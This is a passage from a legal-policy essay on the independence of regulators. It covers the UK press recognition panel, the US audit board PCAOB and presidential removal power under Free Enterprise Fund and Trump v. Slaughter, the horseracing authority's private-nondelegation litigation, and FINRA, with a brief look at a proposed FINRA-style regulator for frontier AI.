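Many publishers object to any official approval of press regulators, however independent the approving body is. The Newspaper Society, a trade body, complained that politicians had drawn up the Charter and ministers had imposed it under the "medieval power of royal prerogative", according to InPublishing's *The ‘Yes, Minister’ Recognition Panel*. Guy Black, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that section 40 held "a gun to the head" of the press. Leveson accepted that the opposition to recognition was principled.

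The panel replies that it has no control over what anyone publishes, that its members are free from outside influence, and that politicians cannot easily change the Charter. This is a good answer to the fear that a minister might use the panel to punish a newspaper, but it does not fully answer the complaint about section 40, because Parliament, not the panel, decided what a publisher would pay for staying out. Black's image left out the court's discretion to make a different order, though a small newspaper could not have counted on a judge to use it. Now that the section is gone, most of the basis for the charge of coercion is gone too, as is most of the reason to join, unless a publisher values the approval for its own sake.

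In June 2025 the panel confirmed that IMPRESS still met the criteria. The panel published its *10th Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2026) in February 2026. According to a summary in The Canary's *Inaccurate, misleading and intrusive press reporting is causing serious harm* (2026), IMPRESS remains the only recognised regulator and most major national publishers are still outside the system. The panel cited polling in which 54% of people wanted a press regulator independent of both government and the industry, while 3% wanted one run by the industry. Those figures suggest support for independent regulation, though not necessarily for IMPRESS. IPSO would dispute that it is run by the industry.

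The panel now wants new incentives. In its *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (June 2026), a response to a consultation on media policy, it blamed "successive Governments" for a fractured system that fails to protect the public. It has also invited publishers to join IMPRESS, reform IPSO until it qualifies or form a new regulator, according to its *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025), but publishers remain free to decline all three options.

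## The US audit oversight board and the President's power to remove officials

An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to audit American public companies, whereas British publishers can decline to join an approved regulator. Congress created the board in 2002 and made its members hard to dismiss. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and in 2026 it let the President dismiss the heads of most agencies at will, which in practice includes the agency that supervises the board.

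### From peer review to a public board

Before 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. Its professional body wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. A private Public Oversight Board supervised these peer reviews, but the profession paid for it, and in 2000 the profession refused to fund special reviews of whether firms were staying independent of their clients. Around the time the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, received a clean peer review from Deloitte & Touche. In June 2002 WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had misstated its accounts by nearly $4 billion, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks.

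The Act gave the PCAOB powers that the old system had lacked. The board sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms, every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors pick particular audits and review the working papers. The board can demand documents and testimony, and it can ban firms and individuals from the business. By 2010 it could fine a firm up to $15 million and a person up to $750,000. A wilful breach of its rules is a federal crime.

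Congress also restricted the accounting profession's influence over the board's membership and funding, the two ways in which the profession had controlled its overseer. Only two of the five members may be qualified accountants, and all five must work full time and may not share in an accounting firm's profits. The money comes mainly from the companies whose accounts the firms audit, so an accounting firm that resents an inspection cannot cut off the board's funds. In January, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), which regulates the securities markets, approved a fee of $306 million for the year, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

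The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget, and must consent to its rules before they take effect. It can also reduce, cancel or increase a penalty the board imposes, and a firm that asks for a review normally does not have to comply with the penalty while the review is pending. But the 2002 Act let the SEC dismiss a member only after a hearing, and only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing authority, or failing without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules.

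### Why the members were officers

The PCAOB inspected Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, published a critical report and opened a formal investigation. The firm and a non-profit group it belonged to sued, asking the courts to declare the whole board unconstitutional. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the board in August 2008 in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2008), with Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissenting. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling by five votes to four on 28 June 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010).

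The government first objected that the firm should have waited for a penalty, appealed to the SEC and only then gone to court. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in the opinion he wrote that nobody should have to break a rule and risk a severe penalty to find out whether the body enforcing it is lawful. A regulated firm can thus challenge an overseer's structure in court before the overseer has punished it.

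The case then depended on whether the board's members were "Officers of the United States". Broadly, an officer is someone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority under federal law. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers.

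Congress had tried to keep the PCAOB outside this system by setting it up as a private non-profit corporation and declaring that its members were not government officers or employees. This allowed salaries far above the government scale ($673,000 for the chairman at the time of the case). Those labels determined the members' status under ordinary statutes but not under the Constitution. The justices relied on a 1995 decision about Amtrak, the passenger railway, which Congress had also declared was not part of the government. Under that decision, a corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes if the government creates it by special law to pursue public ends and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The SEC appointed all five members of the PCAOB.

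Both sides conceded that the board's members were officers of the United States, so the Court did not have to decide how much government involvement makes a private regulator's leaders officers. Lawyers still argue about that question, for instance in challenges to the appointment of staff at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates stockbrokers.

### Two layers of protection

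Everyone in the case assumed that the President could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The SEC could dismiss a board member only for serious misconduct. If the board opened an investigation that the President thought badly misguided, he could not dismiss the members himself. Even if the SEC agreed with him, it might have no grounds to dismiss them, since bad judgment is not misconduct. He also could not dismiss the commissioners for leaving the members in place, because they would have applied the law correctly. Roberts concluded that a President in this position could not ensure that the laws were faithfully executed, and could not fairly be blamed when they were not. He also argued that if two layers of protection from removal were lawful, there was no clear reason to forbid a third.

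The government answered that dismissal was not the only form of control. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States* described the board as "subject to comprehensive oversight and control by the Commission". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the SEC's oversight powers mattered more in practice than the power to fire members. He was surely right about rules and penalties, since neither could stand without the SEC's agreement. The argument is weaker for inspections and investigations. Roberts pointed out that the SEC had no effective power to start or stop a particular investigation, and that cutting the whole board's budget or powers was a clumsy way to correct one member.

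Breyer's second objection, which looks stronger now than it did then, was that the statute that created the SEC contains no protection from dismissal. The majority accepted that the commissioners were protected anyway, then relied on that unwritten protection to strike down the one Congress had written for the board.

The challengers also argued that board members were principal officers, whom the Senate should have confirmed. The ruling on dismissal weakened this argument. Inferior officers work under the direction and supervision of a superior other than the President. Board members clearly had such a superior once the SEC, which already approved their rules and reviewed their penalties, could also dismiss them at will. The SEC's commissioners could lawfully appoint them because the SEC is a free-standing part of the executive branch, and so a "department", and because several people can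 jointly head a department.

Beckstead and Watts wanted the board closed, but the justices struck down only the restrictions on dismissing its members. They found that the rest of the Act could operate without those restrictions, and that nothing showed Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members the SEC could dismiss at will. The firm won its main constitutional argument but was still subject to the board's inspections. The ruling did make board members easier to remove. In June 2021 the SEC dismissed the chairman, William Duhnke, without having to prove misconduct, and invited candidates for all five seats.

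### Trump v. Slaughter

The 2010 decision did not change SEC commissioners' own protection from removal, because nobody had asked the justices to reconsider *Humphrey's Executor*. In that 1935 case, the Court ruled unanimously that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) merely because they disagreed. The Court reasoned that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" and that its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", in aid of Congress and the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies on that model.

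In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the causes listed in the statute and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered that she be allowed to keep working. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. On 29 June 2026 it ruled for the President by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

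Roberts again wrote for the majority. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, so those who use it on the President's behalf must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. Roberts relied on the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision about a postmaster. He found that the FTC was "not a close case" because it writes binding rules under some 80 statutes, decides cases in-house and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars.

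In Roberts's view, all that still remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was the observation that the President need not have the power to remove the officials of an agency with no executive power. He wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

The majority left several questions open:

- It did not decide the position of the Federal Reserve, which may follow the "distinct historical tradition" of the early national banks.
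- It did not rule on protection for the judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court.
- It accepted that some bodies created by Congress have no executive power, and mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist the legislature.

Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, but it still had five votes. The same day, the Court decided a separate case about Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. It voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, Texas Standard reported. That narrow ruling rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

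Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She wrote that the Constitution's only express power to remove officials is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Congress had protected commissioners since 1887, in laws that many Presidents signed. She also denied that protected agencies escape all control, since the President usually names the chair, influences the budget and can still dismiss a commissioner for neglect or malfeasance. Without protection from removal, other safeguards lose their force, such as the rule that no more than three of the FTC's five members may come from one party, because a President can dismiss everyone from the other party. After the dismissals of 2025, only Republicans remained on the FTC.

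Roberts replied that agencies insulated from the President are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. He also pressed Slaughter on the limits of her argument, since if Congress could protect any official whenever that seemed "reasonable", it could remove most of the Justice Department from the President's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had been free to do this for ninety years and had not done it. Her criticism of the Federal Reserve exception is harder to answer. If the founders thought political interference in monetary policy dangerous enough to justify an exception, it is unclear why a nuclear regulator should not have one too.

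### What has happened to the audit board

The ruling removes the layer of removal protection that Roberts had left in place in 2010. The case concerned the FTC, and the SEC's statute has no such protection to strike down. But Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that the absence of that protection from the statute had "generally proved no bar" to the SEC's independence "until today". A President who dislikes something the PCAOB does can now tell the SEC's commissioners to dismiss the board's members, and can dismiss the commissioners if they refuse.

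In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the provision did not qualify for the special process that lets budget bills pass by a simple majority, and the Act that Trump signed that July did not include it. The board was still operating on 5 November 2026, when NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor group says audit board plan would help SEC end quarterly reports* (2026) described the board's plan to change an auditing rule.

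However, the board's 2026 budget, which the SEC approved, was 9.4% lower than the year before and cut the chairman's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. In March the SEC advertised for managers to run a new group that would investigate breaches of auditing standards. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that the SEC might be taking over as the main enforcer against auditors, although the SEC had not said so. One defensible reason for such a move is that the law requires the board to keep its cases confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant complained that firms drag cases out to delay the publicity.

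In June the board proposed rescinding some of its 2024 quality control standards, according to Corso (2026), *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. One of them would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls. By late August the board was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

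None of this proves that anyone gave the board an order. A new chairman may simply want lighter regulation, and the burden of some old rules may have outweighed their benefits. But most of these changes came before *Slaughter*, and the SEC did not need that ruling to make its own changes because its powers over appointments and funding were enough.

### What a statute can still protect

Congress can no longer stop the President from dismissing the heads of an agency that writes binding rules, imposes penalties or sues on the government's behalf, unless an exception applies. A new technology regulator could not plausibly qualify for the exception based on descent from the early national banks. Other kinds of protection remain, and some are useful.

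The President might still be unable to dismiss members of a body that only finds facts and reports to Congress. Congress could create such a body to investigate serious accidents in an industry, as long as the body itself could not issue orders or fines. The scope of this exception is uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies the ruling might transform.

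Lower-ranking officials may also keep some protection. The Court has accepted since 1886 that Congress can restrict the dismissal of inferior officers whom a department head appoints, and the majority in *Slaughter* did not change that rule. This gives the PCAOB's members an argument they lacked in 2010, when the objection was to two layers of protection. If the commissioners have no protection, restoring the members' would create only one layer. I don't expect the argument to succeed, because the Court's more recent cases confine the exception to inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role, and the board writes standards for a whole profession.

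Procedural requirements offer firmer protection. Replacing an agency's leaders does not change its rules. The new leaders normally have to propose a change, invite comments, give reasons and defend the result in court. The Senate must still confirm permanent successors to principal officers. Congress could also provide that certain powers lapse if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal, so that the President would not inherit powers meant for an independent body. Without such a clause, courts usually strike down only the protection and leave the agency's powers in place, as the Supreme Court did in 2010.

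Gorsuch wrote that Congress may have given agencies such broad powers only because it thought the President would not control them, and that judges should now also enforce the limits on delegation more strictly. If a majority of the justices agreed, an overseer with a vague mandate to write rules could lose part of its authority as well as its independence.

### Whether a private board is a better shelter

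*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes regulating advanced AI through a private body modeled on FINRA. It argues that any agency supervising this body will now be under political control, so independence would have to come from the body's non-profit board, "which is beyond presidential removal power".

Being private is not enough to achieve this, since the PCAOB was also a private non-profit corporation. Who chooses the members matters more. Thomas would give the supervising agency only a veto over candidates, so his board would be further from meeting the Amtrak test than the PCAOB was. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the leaders of such a body would still be officers because of the federal power they exercise. The statute would also have to deny the agency any power to dismiss these leaders. Existing law lets the SEC remove the directors of private securities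 regulators for cause, and Congress modelled the PCAOB's protection on that arrangement.

Protecting a private board's members from removal may not protect their decisions. The private nondelegation doctrine requires a government agency to supervise the board, and the President can dismiss the people who run that agency. If the board adopts a strict testing rule that the White House dislikes, the agency can refuse to approve the rule, and it never takes effect. The agency could also reject the board's budget. Thomas proposes limits on the agency's power to edit rules, a duty to give reasons, and judicial review. Those would help, but limits that went too far would bring back the nondelegation problem.

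Congress can also take powers away from a private body. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* describes a bill that would move FINRA's main powers to the SEC, though the bill has made little progress.

A private board would still have some advantages over the current PCAOB. It could keep experienced staff through a change of government, pay them well without asking Congress, and refuse to endorse a weak rule. An agency that wanted the weak rule would then have to write it openly and defend it. The claim therefore holds for the board's members, but much less for their decisions. The board would also lose some independence from industry, since under Thomas's plan an independent candidate needs the support of a majority of the industry's representatives.

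## The US horseracing authority and the Federal Trade Commission

The audit board was not legally private, although Congress declared it so, because a government agency appointed all its members. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which regulates American thoroughbred racing under a 2020 federal law, chooses its own directors, and a federal appeals court has accepted that it is private. The private nondelegation doctrine therefore limits what it may do. The two appeals courts that have ruled since 2025 agree that the Authority may write rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but they disagree about whether it may enforce them.

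### The two coal cases

The Congressional Research Service summarises the two coal decisions in which the Supreme Court laid down the doctrine. *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a law that let the largest producers negotiate wages and hours with mine workers, then bound the other producers in the district to those terms. Large companies could agree to a wage that smaller rivals could not afford. The Court called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because Congress had given the power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same trade. It held that the law denied the smaller producers due process, which the Fifth Amendment requires when the federal government deprives someone of liberty or property.

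Congress amended the law, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld the new pricing system. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change each proposal. The producers presumably still wanted prices that suited them, but the boards were subordinate to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over their activities.

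Courts still ask whether a private body is subordinate in this sense. A body that only proposes prices is fairly clearly subordinate, because a proposed price has no force until an official approves it. Enforcement is harder to judge because it consists of many separate decisions, and an agency cannot undo a search by reversing the penalty a year later.

### From a draft rule to a penalty

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act (HISA) provides for national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. Congress "recognized" a private non-profit corporation, the Authority, to write them rather than creating an agency. The corporation had been registered in Delaware shortly before the Act passed. Four of its nine board members come from the racing industry and five from outside it. The Authority's nominating committee selects them, and only the board can remove a member, by a two-thirds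 vote. State racing commissions can collect fees to fund the Authority. If a state refuses, the Authority charges people in the industry directly, and the state may not then levy fees for a racing programme of its own.

Owners, breeders, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority and agree to obey its rules, including those that require consent to searches. The Authority drafts each rule and submits it to the FTC, which publishes it for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it. The FTC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act and with the rules already in force.

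The Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit investigates trainers suspected of giving horses banned drugs. Another private organisation, Drug Free Sport International, runs the unit on the Authority's behalf. The unit can search a trainer's barn, bring a charge, decide the case and impose a fine or a ban. Its decision counts as the Authority's and takes effect at once. The trainer can ask an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within an agency, to consider the case afresh (*de novo*). The FTC can then review the judge's decision, also afresh. The judge and the FTC can each suspend the penalty during their review, but neither has to. The Authority can also ask a federal court for an injunction, and the Act gives the FTC no role in the decision to seek one.

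These powers are in regular use. The Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings in early June 2026, according to the most recent appeals court opinion on the Act, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026).

### The 2022 ruling and the amendment

The plaintiff in that case is an association of horsemen with some 30,000 members. It first won in November 2022 in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a region that includes Texas and Louisiana. At that time, the Act let the FTC check a proposed rule for consistency but not change it. When the Authority issued a rule on which horseshoes are permitted in races, some commenters objected, and the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. The FTC could recommend a different rule, but the Authority could ignore it. The court held the Act unconstitutional on its face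 because it let a private company, the Authority, make the final decisions on policy.

Congress responded within six weeks, amending the Act in December 2022 to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The wording is close to that of the law on supervising private securities regulators such as FINRA. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended Act in 2023, reasoning that the FTC was now the primary rule-maker because it could replace any rule it disliked. The Fifth Circuit agreed in 2024, but only on rulemaking.

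The horsemen had argued that the amendment left a gap. The FTC still has to approve a consistent rule within 60 days, and rewriting it requires a separate rulemaking, so a rule that the FTC opposes on policy grounds could bind trainers in the interim. Duncan answered that the FTC could close the gap by adopting a rule that delays when new rules take effect. He wrote that consistency review had also become stricter, because the FTC now controls the rules that a new one must be consistent with. Anyone the gap harmed could bring an as-applied challenge.

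This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a safeguard the FTC had not yet adopted. The same court refused to rely on such a safeguard when it considered enforcement.

### Divided courts and a remand

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers, which it had not considered in 2022, because the Authority could investigate, search, charge and sue without asking the FTC. The Sixth Circuit had rejected the same objection in 2023, reasoning that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to control every aspect of enforcement. Later in 2024 a panel of the Eighth Circuit agreed with the Sixth, though Judge Gruender dissented in part and would have followed the Fifth.

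The Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling on 28 October 2024, so the Act stayed in force while the justices considered whether to hear the case, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* explains. Instead of hearing it, they vacated the judgment on 30 June 2025 and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of a decision they had just issued, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*. The Court made the same order in the Sixth and Eighth Circuit cases. Vacating a judgment in this way cancels it without ruling that it was wrong.

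### The telephone fund

The new decision, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, concerned the telephone subsidy fund that a private company runs for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The company projects the fund's spending and telecoms carriers' revenue, and the FCC uses these projections to set the rate that carriers pay each quarter. The challengers argued, among other things, that the company was in effect setting a tax because the FCC rubber-stamped its figures.

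The Supreme Court held that the company was "broadly subordinate" to the FCC. The company made no policy and had to follow the FCC's rules, and the FCC could revise its projections before using them. The justices thought it enough that a private party's recommendation could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and were not concerned with how closely the FCC checked the figures.

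The horseracing arrangement matches this one in some respects:

| | Telephone fund company | Horseracing Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The FCC | The Authority's nominating committee |
| Who approves the budget | The FCC | The FTC, under a rule of its own |
| Policy choices | None | Drafts rules on doping, medication and track safety |
| When its work takes effect | When the FCC adopts it | Rules: on FTC approval. Penalties: at once, unless suspended |
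| Review | By the FCC, afresh | By an administrative law judge and then the FTC, afresh |

Peter Ecabert, the horsemen's general counsel, said that the FTC cannot appoint or remove the Authority's board members and that the telephone company had no comparable enforcement powers, according to TrueNicks. Texas, which had joined the suit, made a similar point about appointments and added that the FTC does not approve the Authority's budget. The Fifth Circuit accepted this but gave it less weight than the FTC's final say over the rules. In practice, the FTC does approve the budget. It approved the 2026 budget by two votes to none, under its own rule on oversight of the Authority, according to EIN Presswire's *FTC Issues Order Approving 2026 Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority Budget*.

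The appeals courts still disagreed after the decision. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again on 17 December 2025. On 11 June 2026, in an opinion by Judge Duncan, the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again but upheld the Authority's role in rulemaking. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled by then.

The Act has stayed in effect, but its effect varies by state. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that Texas racetracks that have not registered with the Authority cannot transmit their races to other states for betting, while tracks in Louisiana still can because an injunction protects them. The Daily Racing Form reported that the Authority called the June ruling "expected" and said it was awaiting the Supreme Court's final decision.

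In May 2026, Oklahoma and the other challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. In August, the Authority and the federal government each asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. The government has asked the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and hold the Sixth Circuit petition until it has decided that case. All three petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, and no later Supreme Court action on them has been reported.

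### Whether the power to supervise is enough

Both appeals courts say that the Authority must be subordinate to the FTC. The Sixth Circuit considers it enough that the FTC could write rules to restrict how the Authority investigates and can reconsider any penalty. The Fifth Circuit asks whether the FTC can stop an investigation, a charge or a lawsuit, and finds that the Act gives it no such power. It contrasts the FTC with the SEC, which can enforce FINRA's rules itself or take that job away from FINRA. Under this reasoning, the FTC needs some legal means of stepping in before enforcement is over, though it does not necessarily have to approve every search.

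Much of the dispute is about when government review takes place. Duncan compared the Authority to a group of private car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, subject to later review by the police and the mayor. He wrote that anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit, even if the mayor cancelled some of the tickets. A driver who pays the ticket to avoid the trouble of an appeal never gets a decision from a public official.

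He also gave real examples. The Authority fined a woman $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years after an alleged doping violation. According to her filing, its investigators had interrogated her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. She appealed to the FTC's administrative law judge but then settled, so nobody in government ruled on whether the penalty was right. In another case, the Authority fined a veterinarian $5,000 and banned him for 14 months for leaving two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. This case is weaker evidence because public officials had the chance to change the penalty, which may well have been harsh. A judge at the FTC reviewed and upheld it, and the Commission declined to take the matter further.

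The government starts by noting that this is a facial challenge, which fails if the Act has even one lawful application. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*. The Authority watches a video of the race and penalises the jockey. The FTC or its judge can then watch the same video and reach its own conclusion. Nobody has searched anything or seized any records, and the government argues that the Authority has only made a recommendation.

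The example answers the objection to searches well, but the penalty is hard to call a recommendation. A recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it, which is how the Supreme Court described the telephone company's projections. A suspended jockey, however, misses races from the first day unless an official agrees to halt the penalty. The FTC's power to halt it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the jockey has to ask and may be refused.

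The government and the Fifth Circuit rely on different parts of the telephone decision. The government stresses that the company had to follow the FCC's rules and that anyone aggrieved could seek fresh review. The Authority is likewise bound by the FTC's rules and subject to fresh review. The Fifth Circuit stresses that the company, unlike the Authority, only gave advice. The Supreme Court listed all of these features but did not say which of them a private body could lack.

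The dispute also concerns the wording of the Act. Under HISA, the FTC, the Authority and its enforcement unit each act "within the scope of their powers and responsibilities", and the Authority has the power to investigate and sue. Duncan concluded that the FTC could not make a rule requiring the Authority to get its approval first, since that would rewrite the division of labour that Congress had enacted. He cited a separate provision on deceptive horse sales, under which the Authority may only recommend that the FTC bring a case, as evidence that Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge when it wanted to.

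The government replies that the Act tells the Authority to propose rules on "investigatory powers", subpoenas and access to premises, and that these take effect only if the FTC approves them. The FTC can also change them. If the text is ambiguous, courts should choose the reading that keeps the Act constitutional. The government seems to have the stronger argument on the limits of a search, because the Act expressly leaves them to FTC-approved rules. Duncan did not deny that the FTC could, for example, require probable cause. He answered that a private body would still conduct the search, and that the horsemen objected to who held the power, not to how carefully it was used.

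A requirement of prior approval is a closer question. On 19 December 2025, two days after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to obtain the commission's consent before issuing a subpoena or filing an enforcement suit. The Authority, which had proposed the rule, says it has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. Duncan's opinion does not discuss the new rule, but on his reasoning it would exceed the FTC's legal authority, since he wrote that the FTC could not use a rule to require approval for lawsuits. The horsemen would then lose a protection because Congress had not provided it.

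The reading is also stricter than the text requires. Under the new rule, the Authority still investigates and sues, and the FTC decides only whether it may go ahead. But a future FTC could repeal the rule, and the Authority's statutory powers would then be as wide as before. The government argues that this possibility is speculative and cannot justify striking down a statute. Designers of an oversight body would be safer writing the agency's power to stop an enforcement action into the Act, where neither a hostile court nor a later commission can easily remove it.

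### Conflicts of interest

*Carter Coal* was about competitors with a stake in the outcome, and the horsemen argued that the Authority had the same conflict of interest. HISA bars from the board anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers, anyone who supplies goods or services to those horses, officials of industry bodies, and the employees and close relatives of all of these. The ban also covers the independent members of the Authority's committees. The horsemen complained that the ban does not cover a stake in a racetrack, and that several members' careers showed they were too close to racing.

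The trial judge rejected the challengers' claim because they had produced only members' biographies and no evidence that any member stood to gain from a decision. He accepted that some biographies might mean that a member was not "independent" as the Act defines it, but that did not prove a financial interest. The Fifth Circuit agreed. The Constitution forbids regulators to profit from their own rulings, but it does not require them to come from outside the industry.

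### Volokh's critique

Alexander Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, denies that the Constitution contains any special rule against giving power to private bodies. Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, argues that judges have run together three kinds of rule, each with its own purpose:

- Some rules limit what Congress can give away. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power, and this applies equally to public and private recipients.
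- Some rules limit who can receive power. Under the Appointments Clause, a person with significant and continuing federal authority must take office in the prescribed way.
- Other rules forbid unfair uses of power. Due process prevents anyone with a financial interest in a case from deciding it.

On this view, *Carter Coal* belongs to the third group. The Constitution barred coal companies from regulating their competitors because the companies stood to gain from doing so, just as it would bar a public judge from taking a share of the fines he imposed. This account is persuasive because the Court rested its holding on due process and emphasized the producers' adverse interests.

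The classification affects how Congress can repair a defective law. Volokh wrote in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine, Part 1*, a shorter version on his group blog, that the Fifth Circuit's 2022 decision reached the right result for the wrong reason. HISA gave the Authority enough guidance to satisfy the first kind of rule. Its real defect was that people with significant federal power had not been properly appointed. Congress should therefore have had the President nominate the directors and the Senate confirm them. Giving the FTC more power would not by itself solve that problem.

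Gulf Coast Racing, which had brought a separate suit in Texas, lost its appointments argument in the Fifth Circuit. The court applied the test from the 1995 Amtrak case and found that the Authority was not part of the government because it was privately incorporated, the government appointed none of its directors, and its purpose was to deal with problems in the racing industry. The last finding is the least convincing, because the Authority's main work is to carry out a federal statute. But the other two were probably enough, since a body must meet all three of the test's conditions to count as part of the government. Duncan added that the Supreme Court's cases on who counts as an officer concerned people already inside the government. A 2007 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supports Volokh's broader view that private people can be officers too, but the judges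 said that only the Supreme Court could adopt that view in place of the Amtrak test.

Gulf Coast warned that Congress could then avoid the Appointments Clause by giving federal power to private companies. The court replied that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this, because a private body can act only under an agency's control. The court's answer depends on a doctrine that Volokh says does not exist. If he is right and the court is right about the Amtrak test, Congress could give a private body sweeping powers as long as Congress supplied some guidance and nobody on the board stood to profit.

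Volokh proposes dropping the Amtrak test for this purpose. He worked with the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, to help draft a Supreme Court brief arguing that courts should look at the power a person holds rather than whether the employer is public or private. Cato's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* says that the directors still have significant authority after the 2022 amendment, because their rules bind people until the FTC chooses to replace them.

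The telephone fund decision, issued two years after Volokh's article, is the best answer to it. The Supreme Court first asked whether Congress had given the FCC adequate guidance, then separately asked whether the private company was subordinate to the FCC. The second question would be hard to explain if private status made no difference, so it is difficult to maintain that current law has no separate doctrine for private delegations. Volokh's claim remains a serious criticism of how judges justify the doctrine. The decision also does not refute the appointments argument, because a company that only makes projections would hardly have significant authority on any view.

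If the Fifth Circuit's view prevails, Congress could save the Authority's enforcement powers by giving the FTC a veto over their use, and the directors could keep choosing their successors. Volokh's remedy would make the directors federal officers. The President could then probably dismiss them at will, given the 2026 ruling on the FTC's own commissioners. The board now answers mainly to itself, but under this remedy it would have much more reason to care what the White House thought of its rules.

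## The US brokers' regulator FINRA and its power to expel members

When Congress amended the horseracing Act in 2022, it borrowed wording from the law on private securities regulators. The main regulator of this kind is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Several courts have approved this arrangement, and the Sixth Circuit cited their rulings when it upheld the horseracing authority. But in November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

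### Membership, rules and discipline

American brokers regulated themselves long before Congress became involved. The New York Stock Exchange traces its origins to a 1792 agreement among brokers, and for more than a century a broker who disliked its rules could trade elsewhere. In the 1930s Congress let private associations register with the SEC and discipline their own members. Only one such association has ever existed. It was founded in 1939 and merged with the New York exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA. By then membership was effectively mandatory, because since 1983 federal law has barred firms from the securities business unless they join a registered body, as Judge Murphy explained in a separate opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *Eric Smith v. SEC* (2026).

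FINRA is a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware. Fees and penalties fund it, and the government does not choose its leaders. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor may have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent connection with one. The public majority gives the board some independence from the firms that fund it. A smaller concern is that collecting penalties gives FINRA a financial interest in punishing people.

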